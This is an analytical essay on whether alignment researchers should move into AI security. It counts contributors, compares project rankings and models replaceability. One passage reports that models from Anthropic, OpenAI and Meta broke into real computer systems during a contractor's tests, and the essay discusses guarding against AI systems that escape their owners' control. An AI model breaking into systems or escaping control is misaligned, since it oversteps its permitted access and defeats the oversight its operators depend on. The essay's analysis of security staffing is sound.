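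The review recommends five problems:

- Keeping models confidential and intact, so that nobody steals the weights or algorithms or tampers with the training.
- Controlling who may use powerful models, so that dangerous abilities reach only authorised people.
- Verifying how computing power is used, for example whether a datacentre is really doing the work its owner has declared.
- Using AI workers that may be untrustworthy, and dealing with AI systems that have escaped their owners' control (two problems).

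Chaver gives ranges for the number of contributors. The table splits the problem of keeping models confidential and intact in two, as the review does, and combines the two problems about untrusted or escaped AI.

| Work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Preventing theft of weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models and training data | 30–50 |
| Controlling who may use powerful models | 2–10 |
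| Verifying how computing power is used | 20–30 |
| Untrusted or escaped AI systems | 6–20 |

The midpoints add up to 119, which matches Chaver's total of about 120 people, or 40 to 60 full-time. Chaver contrasts these problems with three areas that already have plenty of money, talent and attention: testing AI models by attacking them, measuring their hacking abilities, and securing critical infrastructure such as power and water.

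The figures support some of these judgements better than others. Measuring models' hacking abilities has an estimated 70 to 80 contributors and counts as well resourced, while protecting against theft and tampering has 60 to 90 in total and counts as neglected. Chaver must therefore think that protecting models needs far more people than measuring them does. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about need, which headcounts don't measure. So few people work on controlling access and on untrusted or escaped AI that this work looks neglected on almost any view.

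Chaver probably missed some independent and unpublished research, and companies publish little about their own defences. The count also depends heavily on who qualifies as a contributor. By March 2026 the SL5 Task Force alone had a technical group of 100 people, according to Thiergart and colleagues, though many had other jobs at AI companies, datacentres and government bodies. The figure of 120 is best read as a rough count of people trying to advance the field in public, and is a poor guide to how many people guard the companies' systems every day.

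### A second ranking

Gekker and colleagues used a more formal method. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects for importance, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. Two researchers then counted existing efforts that were large enough to make real progress. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

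A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 scores 10 if nobody else is working on it, and 1 if nine other groups are. The formula treats all groups alike, so a team of three lowers the score as much as a team of three hundred. Raters' enthusiasm can also strongly affect the importance scores, because the analysts converted the top rating of 5 into 100 points and a rating of 4 into only 10.

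| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Public library of AI security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for elite attack testing | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The projects at the top of the table are mostly writing and analysis, and a small group could start on them this month. The hardware projects are more important but far harder. Alignment researchers seem well suited to the writing and analysis because they write well and are used to designing tests, but a good specification for elite attack testing requires knowledge of elite attackers, which most of them lack.

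The ranking also involves a conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells attack testing and audits, and Irregular's researchers helped design the scoring method. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The high scores for audits and attack testing still deserve some suspicion, especially because Chaver thinks attack testing already has enough people. The low scores for hardware are more believable, since nobody involved had an obvious reason to want them low.

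### Who cares about the work and who can do it

Chaver thinks people outside the AI safety community are very unlikely to work on untrusted or escaped AI. But few alignment researchers belong to the groups Chaver considers scarcest: mid-career security engineers, engineers who know AI infrastructure and hardware in depth, and people who can write standards or win over policymakers and companies.

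The two claims are compatible because one is about who cares enough to start the work and the other is about who has the skills to finish it. A funder who worries about AI escaping can hire a cloud engineer who has never shared that worry. The engineer can still build a good system, provided that someone, such as an alignment researcher, explains what it must withstand and notices if the engineer has solved an easier problem instead.

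The review's scope also skews its list of scarce skills towards engineers, because Chaver left out the work alignment researchers do best. That work depends heavily on machine-learning research and includes interpretability and experiments on scheming.

The claim that only the safety community will guard against potentially untrustworthy AI workers has also become less convincing. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts has an ordinary commercial reason to control the agent, whatever its views on catastrophe. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked rules for what AI agents may do third in importance, and one of the paper's authors co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents. But few customers will pay to prepare for an AI system escaping, because they have never seen it happen, so that work may well depend on people who already fear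 it.

### What an alignment researcher could do on each problem

A researcher could help find out how strict protections against theft can be before they hinder the research too much. The SL5 draft calls for keeping the weights in sealed enclaves that run only approved code, with strict limits on how much data can leave. Somebody has to work out which experiments need to happen inside, and whether training across several sites is still possible if large amounts of data must be moved on encrypted disks. Researchers know the experiments, but security and hardware engineers would have to build the enclaves.

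Work against tampering offers researchers more scope. Thiergart and colleagues call for new ways to detect hidden attacks in training data, which is still an unsolved problem. This is machine-learning work, and someone who has deliberately trained faults into models already has much of the relevant experience. It may be the best opening on the list for a researcher who does not want to become an engineer.

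To control access, someone has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to restrict and check whether a restricted model still reveals them. Alignment researchers can do both. Identity checks, licensing systems and safeguards built into chips need other specialists. The whole area has at most ten contributors, and it is probably shorter of those specialists than of people who can evaluate models.

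Verifying how computing power is used is mainly a job for hardware engineers and cryptographers. A researcher could help them predict what a normal training run looks like from the outside, or how an owner might disguise one. Two or three such researchers could probably advise every group in the field.

Researchers can help guard against untrusted or escaped AI by judging how far a model can be trusted and testing whether a proposed safeguard fails. Many already do similar work, so this would hardly be a career change. A researcher at a company could start without joining the security team.

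### Employers outside the companies

Chaver expects progress to come in three steps. A policy institute defines a problem, a technical organisation builds a solution, and companies adopt it because they want to buy it or because a standard or law requires it. Policy institutes are the most developed part of this chain, but for many of their proposals, no organisation exists to build the solution.

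RAND is the clearest success at the first step. Chaver notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to its report on model weights. But a company can use RAND's levels to describe its security without adopting the measures they call for. Chaver's other example, verifying the location of advanced chips, went further. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted the idea, the American government's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Institutes like these look for people with a strong technical background in security, policy skills and an understanding of catastrophic risks.

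The SL5 Task Force tries to connect the first step with the second. It is a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology and began in March 2025 with a small core staff. Besides drafting its standard, it plans a roadmap and working prototypes. According to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the Task Force also advises AI companies directly, and Thiergart previously led technical governance research at MIRI, an institute long associated with AI alignment. Thiergart is a documented example of someone from the AI safety community who now works on security, though in standards and leadership rather than daily defence.

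The draft standard, published in March 2026, modifies a catalogue of controls that the American government and many of its contractors already use, so that a company can see what SL5 would add. It concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It does not yet include measures designed for misaligned AI, though its authors expect later versions to. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, with a note that a listing does not imply endorsement. Their involvement makes the standard more likely to be practical, but neither company appears to have promised to follow it.

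Irregular does this work commercially, testing models' hacking abilities and their resistance to attack, and companies use the results. Irregular says in *Introducing Frontier AI Security* that OpenAI has cited its evaluations when releasing several models, and that Irregular and Anthropic wrote a paper together on running models inside protected hardware. Firms like this need security engineers who understand AI systems and people who can attack as skilfully as a state.

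When several AI companies rely on one supplier, a single fault there can affect them all. In August 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular attributed all three incidents to the same fault in its test environment. Anthropic said a misunderstanding had left machines running Claude connected to the internet while the model was told it had no access. Someone who joins an outside firm can therefore improve or harm security at several companies at once.

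Government institutes mostly test models too. The American institute, CAISI, signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release and do related research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). The British institute's job adverts suggest that these institutes are among the easiest places for an alignment researcher to join. Their tests can show that a model is dangerous enough to need better protection, but somebody at the company still has to provide it.

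### Prototypes that nobody uses

An outside organisation can spend years on a tool that no company installs. Suppose a non-profit builds a system that protects weights perfectly but slows computing by 5%. A company that spends $2 billion a year on computing would lose $100 million a year by using it, ten times the $10 million it expected to lose from theft in the example above. Even if the slowdown were only 0.5%, the company would just break even. The company would be right, by its own accounts, to refuse the 5% tool, even if the tool were excellent value for the world.

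Thiergart therefore advises outsiders to work on what the companies' security leads say they need. This makes the companies more likely to adopt the work, but it can lead outsiders to work on problems the companies would have paid to solve anyway. Chaver sees the same difficulty with start-ups, because customers today want much less security than SL5 requires. A sensible compromise is to build something that is useful now and becomes essential later. For example, better protection for AI chips can reassure a bank that its data is safe and also make model weights harder to steal.

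Regulation could change companies' incentives by requiring all of them to accept the same slowdown, so that none falls behind. An unused prototype could then become valuable, because lawmakers find it easier to require something that already works. But such a law may never pass, and a researcher who takes on such a project faces a substantial chance that nobody will ever use the result.

### Money that may be on its way

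Neglect can also end quickly, and AI security already seems to be attracting money much faster than when Chaver counted contributors. SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* reported the investment in September 2025, and Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) named Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as the company's customers. The Frontier Model Forum has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, according to Meserole, and its members now share information about threats. The surge in counterintelligence hiring is another sign of increased spending.

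Most of this money goes to work that already has customers. Irregular's main business is testing models, an area Chaver considered well resourced even before the latest funding. Investment in a testing company valued at $1.5 billion does not pay for sealed datacentres or ways to verify another country's computing. Markets will probably fill the gaps nearest to existing products first, such as control of business agents, and leave work on escaped AI and protection against top-priority state attacks until last.

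A government could pay for those directly. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and Gekker and colleagues suggest shared facilities, subsidies and government attack teams. Nevo is also a senior author of the second proposal, so the two are not independent. No government seems to have committed the money yet. If one did, it could hire thousands of experienced engineers through defence contractors, and a few retrained researchers would contribute very little by comparison.

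However, if Gekker and colleagues are right that SL5 takes at least five years, a programme that starts when money arrives in 2028 will finish in 2033 at the earliest, well after the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Designs, tested prototypes and draft standards could shorten that wait, but somebody has to produce them before there is a customer.

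## Whether a researcher who switches adds capacity or replaces another hire

An alignment researcher who moves into security might produce one of those designs, or might take a job that an experienced engineer would have done better. Telling which requires an estimate of what would have happened without the move. The switcher is the researcher who moves, and the replacement hire is the person who would otherwise have taken the job. Added capacity is the security work that happens only because of the switch.

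### Five premises

The case for switching needs five things to be true:

1. Security is short of people.
2. Alignment researchers can do the work.
3. Security employers would hire them.
4. Without them, the employers would leave the posts empty or fill them with weaker people.
5. The gain to security is larger than the loss to alignment research.

The first premise is true of rare skills at frontier AI companies, but most ordinary security teams lack money rather than applicants. The second is true of some research posts in model-facing security and some work on technical standards, but not of most other security jobs. The third is doubtful for jobs advertised as requiring years of security experience.

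The fourth premise doesn't follow from the others. A company can struggle to fill its hardest posts and still have several good applicants for the one the researcher gets. The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with the third. A post often stays empty because the employer has rejected every applicant, and it would probably reject a newcomer to security too. If an employer readily accepts newcomers, plenty of other people qualify as well. Both premises hold only when researchers have something that other applicants lack, such as skill at testing monitors for AI agents, or when hardly anyone else wants the job.

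The fifth premise depends partly on how easily the researcher's old employer can find a successor, and partly on a judgement about which field needs the work more.

### Calculating added capacity

A simple formula combines the second, third and fourth premises:

added capacity = q(1 − t/T) − r

- q is the switcher's output after retraining, relative to a replacement hire's.
- t is the retraining time, during which the switcher produces nothing.
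- T is the period that matters.
- r is the chance that the employer would have filled the post anyway.

The answer is in units of one ordinary hire working for the whole period. The cases below use a 36-month period, which ends around when the SL5 Task Force hopes to have SL5 available. The numbers are illustrative.

| Post | q | t | r | Switcher's work | Added capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
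| Routine company post | 0.75 | 12 months | 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| New non-profit post | 0.9 | 6 months | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Post needing both skills | 1.2 | 3 months | 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.70 |

The routine post might be in detection and response. The switcher works at three-quarters of the normal rate for two years out of three, and so does half the work of an ordinary hire. The company had a 90% chance of getting an ordinary hire, so on average the switch loses it 0.4 of a hire's work over the three years, or about 14 months.

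The non-profit post might involve preparing for AI systems that escape their owners' control, which few people outside AI safety want to do. A researcher who switches to this post adds about 20 months of work. The post that needs both skills might involve building monitors that still work when an attacker knows about them. Switching to that post adds about 25 months, because the researcher outperforms an ordinary hire and needs little retraining.

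These results depend heavily on r, which is also the hardest of the four numbers to estimate:

| Chance the employer would have filled the post anyway (r) | Routine company post | New non-profit post | Post needing both skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

A switch does harm once r passes 0.5 for the routine post or 0.75 for the non-profit post. A switch into the post needing both skills never does harm, because the switcher does more than an ordinary hire even after losing three months to retraining.

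The formula understates what a switcher adds because it treats a replacement hire as starting on the first day. If the company would have needed nine months to find someone, as may have happened with OpenAI's investigator post, the replacement would work for only 27 of the 36 months. That reduces an r of 0.9 to about 0.68, and the loss in the routine case from 0.4 to about 0.18. The formula also leaves out the time that senior engineers spend teaching the switcher, which has the opposite effect.

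### Would a competent employer hire the weaker candidate?

In the routine case, the company hires a researcher even though a better engineer was probably available. A competent employer wouldn't do that, so the loss of 0.4 is too pessimistic. But correcting it doesn't produce a large gain.

Suppose the company always picks the better candidate. Nine times out of ten it finds an ordinary hire and turns the researcher down, so the researcher adds nothing. One time in ten it finds nobody else and takes the researcher, who does half of an ordinary hire's work. On average, the researcher adds 0.05 of an ordinary hire's work, or less than two months over three years. The researcher will also have spent months on courses and interviews.

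Sometimes the company will hire the researcher instead of an engineer. The switch then adds only the difference between the two, which could be small or large. Rob Wiblin simulated groups of applicants in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrinks as more people apply, and levels out at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability is log-normal, with a few people far better than the rest, the gap can grow, so the person hired in a very competitive round may be harder to replace than the person hired in one with few applicants.

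The second result applies to the best applicant, so it is less encouraging for researchers than it sounds. When an employer hires ten people at once from a log-normal pool, the gap between the tenth and the eleventh is only a twentieth of the gap between the best two. A frontier company filling many security posts is in a similar position, and someone new to security is more likely to be its last hire than its first. Employers also misjudge applicants, and the gaps shrank further when Wiblin added random errors to the employer's assessments.

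Nobody knows how output is distributed among security workers. 80,000 Hours had seen some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspected that a few people are far ahead in creative work such as academic research. By that reasoning, staff who do ordinary detection work are probably fairly replaceable, while an exceptional researcher who invents a new way to catch hidden attacks might be worth much more than 1.2 ordinary hires.

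The switch can still cause a loss if the employer makes a mistake. A security manager who is impressed by a researcher's publications and doesn't test how they handle an incident could easily turn down a better engineer.

### How effective altruists revised the replaceability argument

The reasoning behind r comes from effective altruism, where people have argued about it since at least 2012. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) gave it a standard form in an academic article, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagined a graduate called Sophie who saves ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned hers down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and save perhaps nine. Sophie therefore makes a difference of one life a week.

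MacAskill used this to argue that many graduates should take well-paid jobs and donate much of their income. Few people in such jobs give away much, so a replacement would not have made the same donations. By contrast, MacAskill guessed that half of the good a typical charity worker does would happen anyway. A donor could also fund more than one worker and was free to choose a better charity. Together, these points implied that the donor would do 40 times as much good as a charity worker.

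The article acknowledged in a footnote that replacement can be much more complicated. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, had already criticised the simple comparison between a person and their immediate replacement. The replacement leaves or turns down another job, someone else takes that job, and so on. A full analysis has to count the effect of every step.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which at first sometimes presented the simple version of the argument. It published a correction and an apology in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The article argues that employers often cannot find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and that the top candidate may be much better than the next. Even when there is a good replacement, taking the job frees that person to do something else useful. Todd worried that the simple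 argument had put people off taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd guessed that supply and demand halve a person's impact on average. He also advised people not to give the issue much weight, because careers differ in value by far more than a factor of two and replaceability is very hard to work out.

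This is sensible advice for someone choosing between careers that might differ tenfold. It suits switchers less well, because retraining has already used up much of their advantage. With an r of 0.5, the switcher in the routine post adds nothing, so a correction that Todd could treat as minor determines whether that move is worth making.

### Fixed posts and open doors

The value of r depends a great deal on how an employer sets the number of people it hires. The essay *Slot hiring vs bar hiring* describes two methods. In slot hiring, the employer has a set number of positions and offers each to the best candidate, then to the next best if the first declines. In bar hiring, the employer sets a standard and hires everyone who meets it.

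A newcomer usually displaces somebody if the employer has a fixed number of positions, but usually doesn't if it hires everyone who meets its standard, so in the second case r is close to zero. Todd gave the example of a fast-growing start-up that has 50 employees but could eventually employ 1,000. It might hire every good applicant for years before it had enough staff.

Even under bar hiring, a switcher can displace another hire. Todd's start-up grows only as fast as its managers can take people on, so if a switcher needs a great deal of supervision, the managers may have to delay hiring somebody else. This matters for frontier security teams, which may want to hire many people but have few senior engineers to train them.

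### What the displaced person does next

The formula assumes that the person who would otherwise have been hired does no AI security work. If they take another AI security job, r should be multiplied by (1 − d), where d is the share of the lost work they make up there. When d is 0.5, the result for the routine case rises from −0.4 to 0.05.

Whether d is high depends on who is displaced. Suppose a researcher takes a post at Anthropic that would have gone to a bank's security engineer. The engineer stays at the bank, and the graduate who would have replaced them looks for work elsewhere. Frontier AI gets the researcher in place of the engineer. The benefit of one more person in security goes mostly to the bank, which keeps an experienced employee instead of training a graduate.

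*Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that someone who takes a job an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly be serving the priorities of the people they displace. For example, if a researcher who fears AI catastrophe takes a security job and the displaced candidate goes to work at a bank, the main effect may be better security at the bank, which is probably not why the researcher retrained.

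The result is better if the displaced person shares the researcher's concern and goes to a non-profit that needs them. But Arden Koehler, who interviewed Todd, pointed out that this works only if other good jobs are available. If every useful post in a small field is filled, the displaced person has nowhere to do comparable work. The organisations that want to work on the most neglected security problems often lack money, so d is probably low for many people who would like to join them.

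### More jobs or lower pay

A larger supply of applicants can also increase the number of jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) applies the standard model of supply and demand. When more people want a kind of work, pay falls slightly, so some employers hire more staff and some existing workers leave for other occupations. Each newcomer therefore adds between zero and one job to the total.

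The exact figure depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers change their hiring when pay changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same for the number of people willing to work. In the model:

jobs added per newcomer = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

If demand has an elasticity of 1 and supply an elasticity of 3, each newcomer adds a quarter of a job on average. A thousand new security engineers would lead employers to create 250 extra posts, and 750 people who would otherwise have worked in security would work elsewhere. A single newcomer usually adds no job but occasionally leads an employer to hire one more person.

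80,000 Hours expected each new worker to add less than half a job where workers can easily move between industries, and more than half in charities, where people want the work so much that few leave when pay falls. Cloud security engineers can move between many industries, so a newcomer to infrastructure security probably adds less than half a job. Non-profits that prepare for escaped AI are more like charities. In very specialised jobs where employers can't find enough people, each suitable person adds nearly one job.

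The real elasticities are usually impossible to look up. Of two studies of how nurses respond to pay at a single hospital, one put the elasticity of supply at between 1.3 and 3.8 and the other put it at 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 1, those estimates imply that each newcomer adds between 0.2 and 0.9 of a job.

Whether a researcher who switches adds capacity also depends on how the company sets its budget. Suppose a security team has $9.5 million a year to spend on staff who cost $475,000 each, enough for 20 people. If a large number of applicants lowers that cost by 5%, the team can afford 21. But if managers have approved 20 posts instead of a sum of money, the team still has 20 people and the company saves $475,000. Frontier companies already pay very high salaries for rare skills, so a small drop in pay would probably not lead them to hire many more people.

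### Evidence from visa lotteries and Soviet mathematicians

Researchers can rarely observe what a firm does both with and without a particular hire, but American visa lotteries come close to allowing this. The H-1B visa lets employers bring in skilled foreign workers, and most firms compete for a limited number each year. In some years the government chose among applications at random, so economists can compare firms that won with similar firms that lost.

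*The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) found that winning one additional visa crowded out about 1.5 other workers at the firm, which implies that firms ended up smaller after winning. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) found that a win increased a firm's workforce by 0.83 people, and that the effect lasted at least five years.

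The two studies cover different firms. Mahajan and colleagues studied about 20,000 firms in the 2007 lottery. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on U.S. Labor Markets* (2025) explains that Doran and colleagues studied about 2,750 employers in two earlier lotteries. These employers were larger than the typical H-1B employer, and most had already secured other H-1B workers that year. Doran and colleagues assumed that every win brought the firm one more H-1B worker, whereas Mahajan and colleagues found that each win added about 0.3 college-educated immigrants. Some losing firms may have hired foreign staff by other routes, and some people recruited by winning firms may have taken jobs in other countries.

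The later study is probably the better guide to firms in general, because it covers far more of them and found a similar pattern in the 2020 lotteries. However, most of the extra 0.83 workers had no college degree. College-educated staff, including both immigrants and Americans, rose by only about 0.4 per win. If every win had brought in one skilled worker, r for skilled staff would be about 0.6. It would be lower if some of those workers never arrived.

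Mahajan and colleagues found that firms with fewer than ten employees grew by one worker for each lottery win, while larger firms grew much less. This supports giving a small non-profit a low r and a large AI company a high one, although the values of 0.2 and 0.9 are still guesses. The lottery studies follow firms, so they can't show where displaced people went or what happened to the wider labour market.

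When the number of posts is fixed, even outstanding newcomers may add little. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and about 30% of them settled in the United States. According to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), which summarises research by the economists Borjas and Doran, the newcomers competed with Americans for a fairly fixed number of research jobs and for space in journals. Americans in the same specialities published less, and some moved to weaker institutions. The total output of mathematicians in the United States did not rise substantially.

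The number of jobs in security as a whole isn't fixed, since any organisation can create one. But a company team with 20 approved posts has a fixed number until the next budget, like a mathematics department. A brilliant researcher who joins that team may mostly be taking a job that someone else would have had.

### What alignment research loses

The same reasoning applies to the post the researcher leaves. If someone equally good takes it the next week, alignment research loses almost nothing.

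The best evidence on how firms cope with an unexpected departure comes from worker deaths. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) compares about 34,000 small German firms where a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody did. On average, the firms that lost a worker made only 0.40 extra hires in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. They also kept more of their existing staff. Their workforce was smaller by about a third of a worker in the first year and by 0.12 in the second, with no detectable difference after that.

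Although headcount recovered, Jäger and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual pay, far more than the one month's pay typically found in surveys of hiring and training costs. The cost was higher where few people nearby had the same skills. Alignment teams are small and specialised, so replacing a researcher is probably expensive, although one who resigns may reduce the cost by giving notice and handing over their projects.

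Junior researchers are easier to replace than senior ones because at least 2,000 people were expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. Suppose a junior researcher's employer has a 90% chance of finding a successor after three months, and the successor is 90% as productive. Alignment research then loses about nine months of the junior's work over three years. For a senior researcher, suppose the chance is 50%, the search takes a year, and the successor is 70% as productive. The loss is then about 28 months, not counting the effect on juniors who lose their mentor.

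In the post needing both skills, these losses come with a gain of 25 months of security work. If a senior researcher takes the post, a month of security work must be worth at least 1.1 months of that person's research for the switch to do good overall. For a junior, the figure is only about 0.4 months. But few juniors could do such a job better than an ordinary hire, so the people who would add most to security are often those whose departure would most set back alignment research.

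How much work is lost when someone leaves also depends on how their employer hires. An employer with a fixed number of posts will replace the leaver, perhaps with someone nearly as good. An employer that takes everyone above a bar has already hired the people who could have replaced the leaver, so the work is lost. METR seems to be close to the second kind, since it can raise money but can't find enough suitable people. If a METR researcher took a routine company post, alignment would therefore lose a whole researcher and security would gain very little. The most useful switch is from a crowded team with a fixed grant to a security organisation that has money but can't find staff.

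### Other ways to add staff

Alignment researchers are only one possible source of people for a post that needs security and AI skills. The table applies the same formula to four ways of filling such a post, again with illustrative numbers and a 36-month period. In the last row, r is the chance that another funder would have created the post.

| Method | q | t | r | Added capacity | Who loses a worker |
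|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade an alignment researcher to switch | 1.2 | 3 months | 0.4 | 0.70 | Alignment research |
| Recruit a security professional who would not have applied | 1 | 3 months | 0.4 | 0.52 | A bank or technology company |
| Persuade someone early in a security career | 0.8 | 12 months | 0.4 | 0.13 | A junior security team |
| Fund a new post and hire a security professional | 1 | 3 months | 0.1 | 0.82 | A bank or technology company |

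The researcher adds about six and a half more months of work to security than the professional does. But in the earlier example, alignment loses about nine months of work when even a junior researcher leaves. Recruiting the professional is therefore better overall unless a month of security work is worth at least 1.4 months of the junior's research. The case for recruiting the professional is even stronger for routine posts, where the professional also needs less retraining.

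Direct recruitment adds little when a company would have found someone just as good through its own adverts, so recruiters should focus on people who would not otherwise have considered AI security. Some of them will refuse, as Open Philanthropy found when it searched for a security expert. A bank that loses an engineer this way also loses out, though it can usually choose a replacement from a much larger pool than an alignment team can.

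Persuading people earlier looks weak over three years because they spend so much of that time learning, but it looks better over ten. If the same person loses 12 months to training and then works as well as an ordinary hire, they add half a hire for the whole decade, or 60 months of work. But automation could make much of that work unnecessary, and the most dangerous period may come before the person is ready.

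Whether career advice adds capacity also depends on the stage at which someone gets it. 80,000 Hours observed that British medical schools have a roughly fixed number of places, so a student who takes one adds no doctors, whereas a qualified doctor who stays in medicine probably adds one. There are also too few junior security posts for the people who want them, so an adviser might add more by approaching engineers with two years' experience than by sending more graduates to compete for their first job.

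Funding a new post gives the highest figure in the table, but at $400,000 a year, a three-year post costs $1.2 million, or about $1.5 million for each ordinary hire's worth of added capacity. The training grants in the earlier example cost about $167,000 for each person whose decision they changed. If all those people went into posts needing both skills, one hire's worth of added capacity would cost about $240,000, with employers paying the salaries. If they all applied for routine company posts, where each adds only 0.05 of a hire, it would cost more than $3 million.

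The new non-profit post in the first set of cases exists only because someone funded it, and it produces nothing until someone suitable takes it. If the funder and the switcher each claim the whole 0.55, they count the same work twice. A donor can find out whether the organisation lacks money or a suitable person by asking what it would do with another $400,000.
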